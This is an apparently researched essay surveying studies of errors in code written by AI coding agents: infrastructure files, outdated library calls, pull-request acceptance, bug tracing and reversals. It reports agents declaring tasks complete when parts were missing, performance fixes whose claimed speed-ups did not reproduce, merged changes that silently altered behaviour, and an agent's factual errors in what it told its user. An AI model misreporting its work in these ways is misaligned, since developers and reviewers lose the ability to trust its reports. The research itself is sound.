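Developers who work with agents describe similar problems. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 of them, and 41% said they often saw agents declare a task complete when parts were missing or broken, while 39% reported output that looked plausible but was incorrect. These figures reflect developers' impressions rather than counts of errors, and developers can report only the plausible mistakes they noticed.

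Template-like code can fail in this way too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) gives a first-person account of an AI assistant that added a few web endpoints to an existing service, a very routine programming job. Integration tests, which check whether the parts of a system work together, later showed that it had never implemented pagination, the splitting of long results into pages. The endpoints also accepted invalid customer or record numbers and ignored a search option that the specification explicitly required. Getting these things right doesn't take difficult reasoning, but a quick trial with valid inputs and a short list of results might have missed all of the errors.

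### Why the counts disagree

The coupon fault in the refund function could fall into different categories in different studies. Wang and colleagues would probably call it an incorrect condition in an `if` statement, Sharifloo and colleagues might call it a missed edge case, and DAPLab would call it a mismatch with business logic. It would not appear among the 86,726 errors, because the function compiles and doesn't crash. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes earlier findings on such bugs as scattered.

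Whether a faulty program crashes or gives a wrong result also depends on the surrounding code. Most of the failed HumanEval programs ran, because each was a short function that did not have to fit with other code. In *Experimental Analysis of Productive Interaction Strategy with ChatGPT* (2025), participants used ChatGPT for larger tasks involving several classes and ran into 791 errors. Of these, 420 (53%) were runtime errors, 255 (32%) were logic errors and 116 (15%) were parts the model had not written. Rahman and colleagues found a similar contrast between invented classes, which mostly gave wrong results, and real ones, which mostly crashed.

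Whether researchers count faults before or after repair matters even more. Suppose 100 faulty programs include 60 that crash and 40 that give wrong answers. If an agent repairs nine in ten of the crashes but only one in ten of the wrong answers, 6 crashes and 36 wrong answers remain. Wrong answers rise from 40% of the faults to 86%, although the model is no worse at logic. These repair rates are invented, but in the trading-strategy test by Wang, Wang and He, every program from Claude Opus 5.5 ran and more than a quarter still failed silently.

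An agent can repair only the crashes it sees. If a program fails only on very large inputs, the agent may miss the problem until a test or a customer supplies one. Agents will therefore probably remove nearly all compile errors, most crashes on ordinary inputs, and fewer of the crashes that need unusual conditions. They can often fix a problem once someone has reported it. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that agents wrote 69.6% of the confirmed follow-up fixes to their own merged changes.

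Wrong answers are also much harder to count. A compiler's message identifies a missing import in any project, so a classifier can label tens of thousands of them. But a reader can't tell that code calculates a refund incorrectly without knowing what the company promised its customers. Benchmarks avoid this problem by supplying tests and a reference solution, but most real projects have neither for every rule. Catalogues of errors in real code therefore probably undercount silent failures, by an unknown amount.

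Errors sometimes come from the request. In the ChatGPT study, 11 categories of error came mainly from users who had given too little context, made a mistake or misunderstood the design document. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) closely examines 20 pull requests by GitHub's coding agent. People most often stepped in to suggest another implementation, refine the requirements, point out a bug or correct a misreading of the task. When a developer refines a requirement after seeing the code, the code may already have fully met the original request.

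## Tests on configuration, infrastructure and library code

Configuration files contain almost no logic, so they are a good test of the belief that models write boilerplate reliably. Most of the research concerns infrastructure code, which describes the servers, networks and storage that a company rents from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). In tests, models often got the names of settings wrong or left out required ones. Error messages and documentation help models fix most of these mistakes, but they help much less with settings that work but are unsafe or differ from what the user wanted.

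### How a familiar pattern can be wrong

This firewall rule is written for Terraform, a widely used infrastructure tool:

```hcl
ingress {
  from_port   = 22
  to_port     = 22
  protocol    = "tcp"
  cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"]
}
```

A firewall rule can open port 22, which administrators use to log in to a server remotely, to the address range `0.0.0.0/0`. Such a rule has no decision points and looks like many others in public code, but the range covers every computer on the internet, which is convenient in a tutorial and risky for a billing server. The server works whether or not the range is restricted, so the programmer sees no error.

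Familiar code can also be out of date. Terraform communicates with AWS through a plug-in called a provider, whose major releases remove old settings.

A third difficulty is that each type of resource has its own required fields. A subnet, for example, must specify the network it belongs to. The 199 types of AWS resource in one Terraform benchmark have about 4,400 settings in total, so a model needs to know more than the general form of a Terraform file to write a valid one.

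### Terraform files by GPT-4o

*IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 458 requests for AWS infrastructure. Terraform first validated each generated file and planned the changes it would make, using software that imitates AWS on a local computer. If that worked, a second program checked whether the file contained the infrastructure the user had asked for.

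The researchers had to repair the benchmark first. Only 59% of its reference files passed the planning step, and 117 of the 458 checks for user intent contained errors or were too strict. GPT-4's score of 19% on the original version may therefore have been too low.

They then tested whether documentation helped. The simplest method added the five most relevant excerpts from the provider's documentation to each request. Another looked up each resource's settings in a structured database. The best-scoring version added clearer descriptions and a search for relevant optional settings. The results cover 457 requests.

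| | No documentation | Excerpts | Structured lookup | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid files | 170 (37.2%) | 321 (70.2%) | 367 (80.3%) | 380 (83.2%) |
| Valid and as requested | 124 (27.1%) | 240 (52.5%) | 267 (58.4%) | 286 (62.6%) |
| Valid but not as requested | 46 | 81 | 100 | 94 |

Documentation cut the number of invalid files from 287 to 77 but doubled the number of valid files that did not match the request. About three-quarters of GPT-4o's valid files matched the request with or without documentation, so the mismatches increased because more files were valid, not because the model had become worse at following requests. Terraform's error messages would not have revealed these mismatches.

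In one mismatch, GPT-4o was asked for a "serverless" cluster of a messaging service with three broker nodes and defined an ordinary cluster instead. The request was arguably contradictory, since a serverless product is meant to free the customer from choosing the number of servers.

### Outdated or invented?

Nekrasov and colleagues gave every error two labels, one for where it surfaced and one for what the model did wrong. Errors surfaced in the syntax, in the schema (the provider's list of permitted settings), at runtime, or in the check against the user's intent. The model either got a fact wrong, left something out, misjudged the context or broke the structure of the language.

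When GPT-4o had no documentation, Terraform reported 774 errors in its code. Of these, 94.5% were schema errors and 1.5% were syntax errors. Under the second set of labels, 65.0% were wrong facts and 26.5% were omissions. GPT-4o thus made few syntax errors but often got wrong which settings a particular resource has.

The researchers searched the provider's change log from 2017 to April 2025 to check whether each rejected name had once been valid or had never existed. They counted a name as outdated if the log recorded it as deprecated (marked for removal by the maintainers) and as invented otherwise. Of the 326 rejected settings, 17 (5.2%) were outdated and 309 (94.8%) were invented. All 44 rejected resource types were invented.

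This method probably overstates how many names GPT-4o invented. A real setting on the wrong resource would count as invented, and so would an old setting whose removal was worded differently in the log. Even so, if GPT-4o had mainly been repeating old documentation, many more of the rejected names should have appeared in the log as deprecated.

Outdated names were more common among the errors that Terraform did not report. Terraform accepts a deprecated name until a later major release removes it, so a file that uses one can still pass validation. Of the 42 errors that only the check for user intent found, 10 involved an outdated resource. The numbers are small, but they suggest that validation misses much of the outdated code.

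### Errors that appear on deployment

Validation also misses problems that depend on the cloud account. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six models write files for 153 tasks in CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure language, and deployed the files to a real AWS account. 42.7% of the files with correct syntax failed to deploy.

The most common error was a missing value, such as the name of a login key or an existing network. The models seem to have written code for customers who already had these things and would fill in the names. That is reasonable for many companies, but the test account was empty.

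On the first attempt, Claude 3.5 wrote a deployable file for 30.2% of the tasks, the best result of the six models. The researchers then sent error messages back to the models and let them try again. Within 15 attempts, Claude 3.5 succeeded on 95.5% of the tasks, and the average for all six rose from 24.6% to 74.8%. When a cloud engineer added hints, every model exceeded 90%.

For a sample of 51 tasks, an expert listed the resources and settings that each file needed. On average, only 25.2% of the deployable files had them all, though some of the others may have been based on a reasonable reading of an ambiguous request.

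Zhang and colleagues also ran the files through Checkov, a program that checks infrastructure code against security rules. The files passed 75.3% of the individual rules, but only 8.4% of the files passed every rule that applied to them. For comparison, a file with a 75.3% chance of passing each of nine independent rules has about an 8% chance of passing all nine. Errors can therefore compound across the settings in template-like code, as they can across the decisions in logic-heavy code.

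### Calls to a changing library

Ordinary programs have a similar problem with the libraries they use. Suppose the billing company wants to count its refunds by size:

```python
import scipy

refunds = [5, 10, 45]
counts, edges = scipy.histogram(refunds, bins=[0, 20, 40, 60])
```

With an old version of SciPy, a library for scientific computing, `counts` is 2, 0, 1: two refunds below $20, none from $20 to $40 and one above. Newer versions no longer have `scipy.histogram`, so the last line stops the program with an error. Importing NumPy, a related library, and calling `numpy.histogram` with the same inputs fixes this. The old line was correct when people wrote much of the code that models learned from. A reviewer could easily overlook the problem, but running the code exposes it. If a library changes a function's default behaviour instead of removing it, an old call may keep running and give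 a different result.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested 11 models on 270 changes to eight Python libraries. The library had deprecated or removed a function in 45 cases, modified one in 128, and added one in 97. They described each change to the models and asked for a short program that used the updated function.

With only the description, 74.64% of the programs made some use of the update, and 42.55% of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised these figures to 92.87% and 66.36%. Counting every program, the share that used the update and ran rose from about a third to 58%. Models had the most trouble with modified functions. They often called the right function but did not account for a change to its inputs, perhaps because the old form was so familiar. Asking the models to reason first and then check their code raised the share of update-using programs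 that ran from 66.36% to about 74%.

These results do not describe current models, because the researchers chose models trained before December 2023 so that the changes would be new to them. Most of the models were also small. Even in the best set-up, among programs that used the update but did not run, nearly half failed for other reasons, such as syntax errors. Some failures would be harmless in practice. For example, GPT-4o mini ignored the new function `numpy.unique_values` and used the older `numpy.unique`, which still works.

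Earlier tests found the same weakness when models were not given a description of the change. According to Ashik and colleagues, *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2025) found that models used deprecated calls 25–38% of the time across eight Python libraries. In GitChameleon 2.0, a benchmark that asks for code for a particular library version, the best models succeeded on 48–51% of the tasks. None of these figures comes from an agent that could check which version was installed and run its code.

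### Unsafe settings

Models can write secure infrastructure code, but they seldom do unless asked. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four small open models on 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks. The three large models wrote valid files 79–85% of the time. When the request did not mention security, only 11 of their several hundred valid files passed Trivy, a scanner that looks for serious weaknesses, and none passed Checkov, a second scanner.

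General advice to encrypt data and block public access helped a great deal. A list of the exact rules helped two of the three models further. With the list, 92.5% of Claude Opus 4's valid files and 79.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's passed the Trivy scanner. GPT-5.4 did worse with the list than with the general advice, and only about 16% of its valid files passed. It added more elaborate protections, such as encrypted logs, whose parts depended on one another in ways the scanner could not resolve.

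The flaws differed by type of resource:

- **Storage:** Nearly all of GPT-5.4's passing files were for simple storage tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two of the small models sometimes wrote storage settings in a form that the current AWS provider no longer accepts.
- **Encryption keys:** Even with the exact rules, GPT-5.4 hardly ever passed these tasks. In some of its files, a key and a log each required the other to exist first, so Terraform could create neither.
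- **Networks:** Models often failed to record network traffic or to restrict the default firewall. On one task with two subnets, even Claude Opus 4 passed only three times out of eight.

The two Checkov rules that the models broke most often require a storage bucket to send event notifications and to keep a copy in another region. Many companies could sensibly do without either, so a file that fails Checkov is not necessarily dangerous. The same caution applies to the 8.4% that Zhang and colleagues reported. The scanners come from security vendors, which have some commercial interest in rules that find problems.

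Human engineers break these rules too, so a comparison with their work is more informative than a pass rate. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran three scanners on 1,196 model-written files and 634 human-written templates. Smaller files tend to have more findings per resource, so Shaw compared files of similar size. The models' files had 3.2 to 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human-written templates, depending on the model and its settings.

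The gap was largest for the simplest files. Model-written files with one resource had 4.9 times as many findings as human-written ones. For files with twenty or more resources, the ratio was only 1.4, and the difference was not statistically significant. One would expect the opposite pattern if the most routine code were the safest.

However, 52 of Shaw's 100 requests asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open login port, and most of these were simple tasks. A model that follows these requests will score badly on them. With them excluded, every model's rate was still at least 2.4 times the human rate. Only 15 requests described a function without mentioning security either way, too few to measure what models do by default. The human templates also came from public collections of production-style and reference code, which may be written more carefully than the code companies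 write for themselves.

None of these experiments covers flaws in web applications, such as forms that let an attacker run database commands. For application code, Shaw and Vargas et al. both cite the finding that about 40% of GitHub Copilot's programs in security-sensitive situations were vulnerable. That finding dates from 2022, so it is weak evidence about current models.

### Agents that can run the code

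A current agent can look up a library's documentation, see which version is installed and run the program. In experiments with older models, documentation reduced GPT-4o's factual errors from 502 to 61, and error messages let Claude 3.5 repair most of the files that had failed to deploy. Newer agents should do at least as well, so invented settings and calls to removed functions should rarely remain in the code if the agent can run everything. But a company may not want to give an agent access to a live cloud account, and the agent would then miss errors that appear only on deployment.

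Agents that can run code are still unreliable at some kinds of infrastructure work. *InfraDev* (2026) tested six agents on developing the software that trains and runs AI models. Each agent had up to two and a half hours per task on a machine with eight graphics processors. GPT-6 Sol did best, solving 38.9% of the tasks, while GLM 5.3 solved 25.0%. These tasks are far from boilerplate, so the scores do not show how often agents make errors in configuration files.

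Scanners can also give an agent feedback on security. After Vargas and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the scanners' findings once, the share of its valid files that passed Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%, although the two sets of files were not identical. Checkov's findings were harder to fix because they often required adding new resources instead of changing a setting.

The table shows which check would normally reveal each kind of fault.

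| Fault | First check likely to reveal it |
|---|---|
| Invented setting | Validation |
| Removed library function | Running the code |
| Name of a network that does not exist | Trial deployment |
| Deprecated resource that still works | Warnings or release notes |
| Login port open to the internet | Security scanner |
| Permission wider than the task needs | Scanner in obvious cases, otherwise a person who knows the task |

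Permissions are the hardest of these to check. Suppose the billing company's website has to show customers their invoices, which are stored in an AWS bucket. An agent could give it this permission:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

The website can now read the invoices, but it can also delete them and everything else in the company's storage. The file is valid, it deploys, and every test of the invoice page passes. A scanner will probably flag the asterisks. But if the agent instead allows the website to read and delete files only in the invoice bucket, the permission looks ordinary, and a scanner can't detect that the website never needs to delete an invoice.

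Feedback from running the code can make this worse. If a permission is too narrow, the program stops with an "access denied" message, and the agent widens it. A permission that is too broad produces no such message, so the agent has no reason to narrow it.

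## Pull requests in real projects: acceptance, defects and reversals

Pull requests show how agents' code fares on work that real projects need. Maintainers merge agents' documentation more often than their features and bug fixes, which fits the belief that routine work is safer. But whether a pull request is merged also depends heavily on the project and on who opened it, and some merged changes contain errors that nobody noticed. Studies differ on whether agents cause more defects than people do, and hardly any separate their results by type of change.

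### Acceptance by type of change

Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Pinna and colleagues analysed 7,156 of them, opened between December 2024 and July 2025 by Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Cognition's Devin. They included only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had commented on or reviewed.

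*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) covers 33,549 pull requests from the same collection, whether or not they had been reviewed. It counts pull requests that were still open as not accepted, and it reports a separate acceptance rate for each agent. In the table, the column for all agents shows the average of these rates, weighted by the number of pull requests. The last three columns show the three agents with the most pull requests.

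| Type of change | Reviewed and closed | All agents, no review required | Codex | Copilot | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 84.0% | 69% | 84% | 44% | 57% |
| Documentation | 82.1% | 84% | 92% | 61% | 71% |
| Set-up of automated checks | 75.0% | 79% | 86% | 63% | 61% |
| Build configuration | 72.5% | 75% | 87% | 50% | 58% |
| Restructuring | 71.2% | 70% | 80% | 48% | 57% |
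| Features | 66.1% | 71% | 81% | 38% | 54% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% | 65% | 82% | 42% | 43% |
| Tests | 61.5% | 79% | 84% | 37% | 50% |
| Performance | 55.4% | 55% | 68% | 27% | 35% |

All five agents had higher acceptance rates for documentation than for features, by 11 to 23 percentage points, and performance work had the lowest rate in both samples. The results for chores and tests varied more between the samples. Chores had the highest rate among reviewed pull requests but a middling one in the larger sample. Tests ranked near the bottom among reviewed pull requests but near the top in the larger sample, partly because Codex, which had high acceptance rates for every type of pull request, opened 86% of the test pull requests there.

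Pinna and colleagues call the type of change a dominant factor in acceptance, but for bug fixes the choice of agent mattered more. Maintainers in their sample merged 83.0% of Codex's fixes and 45.6% of Devin's. That gap of 37 percentage points is larger than the 29-point gap between chores and performance work. All five agents now run on much newer models, so the differences between types of change are more informative than the rates.

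The labels do not separate logic-heavy from template-like code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) used narrower categories. They used software to group 9,428 agent pull requests from 489 popular Python projects by the wording of their descriptions, then checked and combined the groups into 24 topics. Maintainers merged high shares of changes to licences and to assets such as images, but much lower shares of new functions, which fits the common belief.

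But changes to templates in JSON, a common format for settings and structured data, also had one of the lowest rates, even though such files contain almost no logic. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that a small error in a template can spread to every component that depends on its format. The gaps between topics also narrowed over time, and most topics had fairly similar rates in the last quarter of each project's period of agent use.

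### Why a merge is weak evidence of correctness

Pinna and colleagues point out that maintainers might merge more documentation because they review it less strictly. The number of comments does not clearly support this. In the larger sample, Copilot's documentation pull requests averaged 1.85 human comments and its bug fixes averaged 1.04. Devin's and Cursor's documentation also drew more comments than their fixes, while Codex and Claude Code showed little difference. But Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran found no review comments on 90.6% of pull requests, and on 98.2% of Codex's, so most decisions leave no record of how carefully anyone read the code.

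The person who merges the code is often the one who asked the agent to write it. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, so somebody else has to merge them. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code usually work through the account of the person using them, who may be able to merge the result alone. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 performance fixes by six agents. Among the fixes that were merged, users had merged their own agent's work in 81% of cases for Codex, 95% for Cursor and 84% for Claude Code. Of these 306 merges, 209 happened within an hour, and nearly all were made without a written comment.

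One of these quick merges contained a silent failure. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that draws sound recordings, used Codex to make zooming faster by storing a recording's frequency data instead of recalculating it at every zoom. Codex's 19-line change checked whether a stored copy belonged to the current recording, but it never saved the information needed for that check, so the program kept recalculating the data. The owner merged the change four minutes after opening it.

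Maintainers can also treat identical code differently depending on who submits it. In crewAI, a project for building AI agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that, according to its description, put duplicate results into a model's prompt. The pull request received an automated review but no approval, and Devin closed it after eight days without activity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed the same deletion. Another contributor approved it after seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later.

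Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 agent pull requests with 953 human ones from five projects in the first half of 2025. Almost all the agent pull requests came from Devin. The projects merged 41% of the agent pull requests and 80% of the human ones. Once someone other than the author had approved a pull request, the rates were nearly equal, at 95% and 96%. Without such approval, the projects merged 12% of the agent pull requests and 61% of the human ones, mostly because human authors merged their own work. When only merges by someone other than the author are counted, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people.

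Rejections do not reliably indicate bad code either. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 early Claude Code pull requests with 567 that the same developers had written without it. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. They rejected Claude Code's work mainly for project-related reasons, such as a competing solution or the size of the pull request, and less often for flaws in the code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a separate study of 717 agent pull requests, in which the agent's failure to complete the task correctly accounted for only 35.7% of rejections. Some rejections involve no human decision. In the performance study, Devin closed 37 of its own fixes after a week without activity.

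Conversely, many accepted pull requests needed more work first. Watanabe and colleagues found that developers revised 45.1% of the Claude Code pull requests before merging them, and nearly half of these revisions included bug fixes. Developers also revised 41.5% of their own pull requests before merging.

A project's record of merging agent pull requests predicts acceptance better than most features of the code. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of the performance fixes, while those that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Qi and colleagues found no clear link between acceptance and the type of inefficiency, the presence of tests or any reported measurements. Fixes that mainly replaced existing code were accepted more often than fixes that mainly added new code, even within the same project. Because acceptance varies so much between projects,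 the rates by type of change may partly reflect which projects ask agents for each type.

### Running the performance fixes again

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has asked maintainers to judge agents' code directly. Qi and colleagues instead ran some of the code. Performance fixes suit this approach because they often include a measurable claim, such as "twice as fast". They also have to leave the program's results unchanged. The most common technique was caching, or storing a result for reuse. Caching is a familiar pattern, but a programmer has to decide when a stored result is out of date, which depends on the program.

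Maintainers merged 57% of the closed performance fixes and gave no reason for 61% of the rejections. The researchers drew a sample of 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement, and managed to run 23 of them. For each one, an AI agent timed the old and new versions three times on the same task. The researchers counted a numerical claim as reproduced if

*r*ₘ − 1 ≥ ½(*r*꜀ − 1)

where *r*꜀ is the claimed speed-up and *r*ₘ is the measured one, each calculated as the old cost divided by the new cost. A fix that claimed to make something three times as fast had to make it at least twice as fast.

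Only 6 of the 23 claims met this standard. Another 4 fixes helped, but by less than half the claimed amount. Of the remaining 13, six made the program slower, five made no measurable difference, one crashed, and one did not contain the change it described. A fix for the scheduling service Cal.com was 25% slower than the old code and returned only half the available time slots for one time zone. In 16 of the 23 cases the agent had to invent the timing task, so some fixes might do better on the projects' real workloads.

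Qi and colleagues also ran 30 merged fixes, with 12 runs of each version at three input sizes. Of these fixes, 18 delivered a real improvement that matched any claimed figure, 3 improved the program by less than claimed, and 9 had no significant benefit or made it slower. These results don't show that maintainers are good at picking fixes that work, because the researchers selected the merged fixes differently from the other group and measured them by a different standard. They warn against comparing the two groups.

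More worryingly, 14 of the 30 merged fixes changed what the program did in ways their descriptions did not mention. In 10 of these, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. One fix changed a permission check so that a failed condition on a lower-level role could override a permission inherited from a higher one. None of the projects' tests for these fixes covered the affected inputs.

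Another of the 14 sped up a search through a list of keys by using binary search, which compares the target with the middle item and then discards half of the list. The search became 4.8 times as fast with 600 keys but 9% slower with four. However, the new version could miss a key when the keys had been inserted in descending order. For example, if the list is 30, 20, 10 and the program is looking for 10, it sees that 10 is smaller than the middle item, 20, and looks to the left, where it finds only 30. Although binary search is a familiar algorithm, the error arose from an assumption about how this program stores its data.

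The tests that came with the merged fixes often gave no evidence that the fix had improved anything. In 17 of the 28 cases where they ran on the old code, they passed there too. One rejected fix included a test that allowed 100 milliseconds for an operation that the old code already completed in about 0.04 milliseconds.

### Issues found in review

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) gives less favourable results for AI-written code. The company compared 320 pull requests that showed signs of AI co-authorship with 150 that did not. The AI group averaged 10.83 issues per pull request and the other group 6.45, a ratio of about 1.7. Logic and correctness issues were 75% more common in the AI group.

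The increase in logic issues does not show that AI is particularly weak at logic, because the total number of issues rose almost as much, by 68%. Readability problems were more than three times as common, and formatting problems 2.66 times as common. CodeRabbit's logic category also includes misconfigurations and incorrect dependencies, which often occur in template-like code. The comparison does not separate results by type of change, so it does not show whether features contained more errors than configuration updates.

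CodeRabbit sells an AI code review tool and recommends it in its report as part of the solution. The company also counted issues per pull request, so a group with larger pull requests would tend to have more issues even if its code were equally good.

CodeRabbit inferred authorship from signals in the pull requests, and it acknowledges that some of those it labelled human may have involved AI. Relying on a single signal can miss most of an agent's work. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) combined several methods to search more than 180 million code repositories and identified 850,157 commits involving Claude Code in one snapshot. A search for its bot account alone found 3.3% of them. If CodeRabbit mislabelled some AI-assisted code as human, the two groups would probably look more alike than they really were, so mislabelling of this kind does not by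 itself explain the difference.

### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

To find out which merged changes caused bugs, researchers usually work backwards from later fixes with a method called SZZ, named after its inventors' initials. They first search for commits whose messages contain words such as "fix", "bug" or "crash". For each line that such a commit changed or removed, they use Git, the software that stores a project's history, to find the earlier commit that added or last changed the line, and they count that commit as the cause of the bug.

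Suppose an agent wrote the faulty version of the refund function, which checks whether a coupon is valid today. Months later, a programmer changes `now` to `sub.period_start` in that line, with the commit message "Fix coupon refunds". Git shows that the agent's commit was the last to change the line before the fix, so the method correctly traces the bug to the agent.

The method can also identify the wrong change. If somebody had renamed a variable in that line in the meantime, Git would point to the renaming. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, mentions this weakness, along with commits that mix several changes. The method is also likely to undercount errors in which an agent left out a rule, such as a check for duplicate email addresses in the customer endpoint, because the repair may only add new lines and leave no old line to trace.

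Mazloomzadeh and colleagues applied SZZ to 2,275 merged agent pull requests and 2,275 merged human ones from the same projects and periods. Agent pull requests were less likely to contain a commit that caused a bug, but the difference was tiny and statistically significant in only one of the four periods. They did not break down this result by type of change.

The paper also cites an earlier test of the same software, in which only 39% of the commits it flagged had really caused a bug (its precision), and it flagged 67% of those that had (its recall). Errors on this scale can make a real difference look smaller. Suppose 100 of 1,000 human pull requests and 50 of 1,000 agent ones caused a bug. The software would then flag about 172 of the human ones, 67 correctly and 105 wrongly. If it also wrongly flagged 105 agent pull requests, it would flag about 139 agent ones altogether. The agents would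 have caused half as many bugs, but their measured rate would be only about a fifth lower.

### Reversals within 90 days

A reversal, or revert, is a commit that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for commit messages that indicated a reversal. By this measure, projects reversed 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for Copilot (12.5%), Cursor (11.4%) and Claude Code (10.5%) did not differ clearly from the human rate.

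The five agents together have a reversal rate of about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but only because Codex contributed three-quarters of their pull requests. It would therefore be misleading to say that agents' code in general is reversed less often than people's. Even for Codex, Kraishan could not tell whether the lower rate came from better code or easier tasks.

The measure is also approximate. To limit the data, Kraishan checked only the file that each pull request had changed most. A reversal of somebody else's change to that file could count against the pull request, and a rewrite of faulty code that was not labelled as a reversal would not count. The study does not give separate rates for features, fixes or other changes, so it cannot show whether projects reverse logic-heavy code more often.

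### Breaking changes

A breaking change alters a part of a program that other code relies on. If an agent added a required `currency` input to the refund function, every existing call to `refund_cents(sub, new_plan, now)` would fail until someone updated it. Checking the coupon on the wrong date would not be a breaking change in this sense, because the function's name and inputs would stay the same.

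In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in Python projects from AIDev. Their software compared each edited piece of code before and after a commit, looking for 17 patterns, such as a removed function or a changed input. It found a potential break in 3.45% of agents' file changes and 7.40% of people's. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 94 flagged changes, and one confirmed 90 and the other 88.

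Unlike the studies of bugs and reversals, this one separates the results by type of change:

| Type of change | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Restructuring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Of all the types of work agents did, chores had the highest rate of changes that could break other code, which fits the earlier evidence on configuration and libraries. Yet Pinna and colleagues found that maintainers accepted reviewed chores more often than any other type of work.

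However, a break is not always a mistake. A chore may deliberately remove an old function that no other program uses any more. Ferdous and colleagues could not check this, so they call the breaks "potential". They suggest that agents need to understand existing code better when they restructure or maintain it, but the purpose of such work may explain part of the difference.

The lower overall rate for agents is also hard to interpret. In the filtered data, human pull requests averaged about 36 file changes each and agent pull requests about 5. A few very large human projects or pull requests could strongly affect the human rate. Agents may also have received smaller, more self-contained tasks, which offer fewer chances to break anything.

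### Why the studies disagree

CodeRabbit found more problems in AI-assisted code, while most measures of later bugs and reversals showed little difference or better results for agents. These results can all be correct, because the studies count different things. CodeRabbit counts unclear variable names and untidy indents as issues, but these rarely lead to a bug fix or a reversal. Reviewers may also fix serious errors before a merge, in which case the studies of later bugs and reversals would not count them.

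Security results depend on how flaws are detected. CodeRabbit reports up to 2.74 times as many security issues in AI-assisted pull requests as in human ones. Kraishan found a possible security weakness in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones, using software that searched new lines for text patterns, such as a password written directly into the code. CodeRabbit's main findings included insecure object references, where a program lets a user open a record without checking that it belongs to them. This flaw is often a missing check, so a text search would have little to find.

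Agents and people also do different work. Watanabe and colleagues found that 22.1% of Claude Code's pull requests involved documentation and 18.8% involved tests, compared with 14.0% and 4.5% of human pull requests. Suppose both groups introduce a bug in 10% of their code changes and none of their documentation changes. If documentation makes up 30% of the agents' changes and 10% of the people's, the overall bug rates will be 7% and 9%, so agents will look safer even though their code is equally error-prone.

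Results also depend on which agents a study includes, as the gap between Codex and Devin shows. Collections of pull requests cover some agents much better than others. Khosravani and Mockus found that counting pull requests missed 79% of the projects whose commits showed use of Claude Code. They also found that agents working through pull requests, such as Codex, mostly built features, while agents working directly in a developer's editor or terminal, such as Claude Code, mostly did maintenance. Ferdous and colleagues found more potential breaking changes in maintenance, so studies of pull requests may miss much of the agents' riskier work.

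### Errors fixed before the commit

Even a complete record of commits leaves out the errors that an agent makes and repairs while working. Leith counted some of these in a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote over several weeks. The program recovers the message formats that Apple's software uses to exchange and store data. One person gave Claude 678 instructions in 25 sessions but wrote none of the code or tests. Claude's work produced 210 commits and a test suite about as long as the program.

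Leith searched the full session logs for code that failed a test and that Claude corrected before committing. The tests caught a real error in this way 14.3% of the times Claude generated code. Studies based on pull requests would not count these errors. But the figure excludes errors that the tests missed, and because Claude also wrote the tests, a misunderstanding of the task could have affected both the code and the tests. The project also had only one user and no human-written version for comparison.

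Leith also used the logs to check what Claude told the user about the program. Claude was right 94.3% of the time when it reported or verified a fact, 89.3% when it diagnosed the cause of a problem, and 79.4% when it proposed a design change. Between a fifth and a quarter of its responses contained at least one factual error, so a developer who relies on an agent's explanation instead of reading the code can approve a change for the wrong reasons.

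## Expert judgement of code that passes its tests

Unit tests don't show whether a change duplicates code the project already has, or whether the next programmer can understand it. Maintainers care about both because they have to look after the code for years. Acceptance rates in live projects reflect maintainers' judgement only roughly, since many merges get hardly any review. Several organisations have therefore had experienced programmers read agents' code closely or write down rules for judging it.

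Much of this work grew out of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024 and which soon became the usual benchmark for coding agents. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of an issue, and edits the code to fix it. Hidden unit tests then run on the result. Some fail on the original code and should pass after the fix. The others should pass both before and after, to check that the change broke nothing else. By mid-2025, the best models solved 70–75% of the tasks. If passing the tests reliably meant that a maintainer would accept the change, agents could already have taken over most small bug fixes.

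### Fifteen changes by one agent

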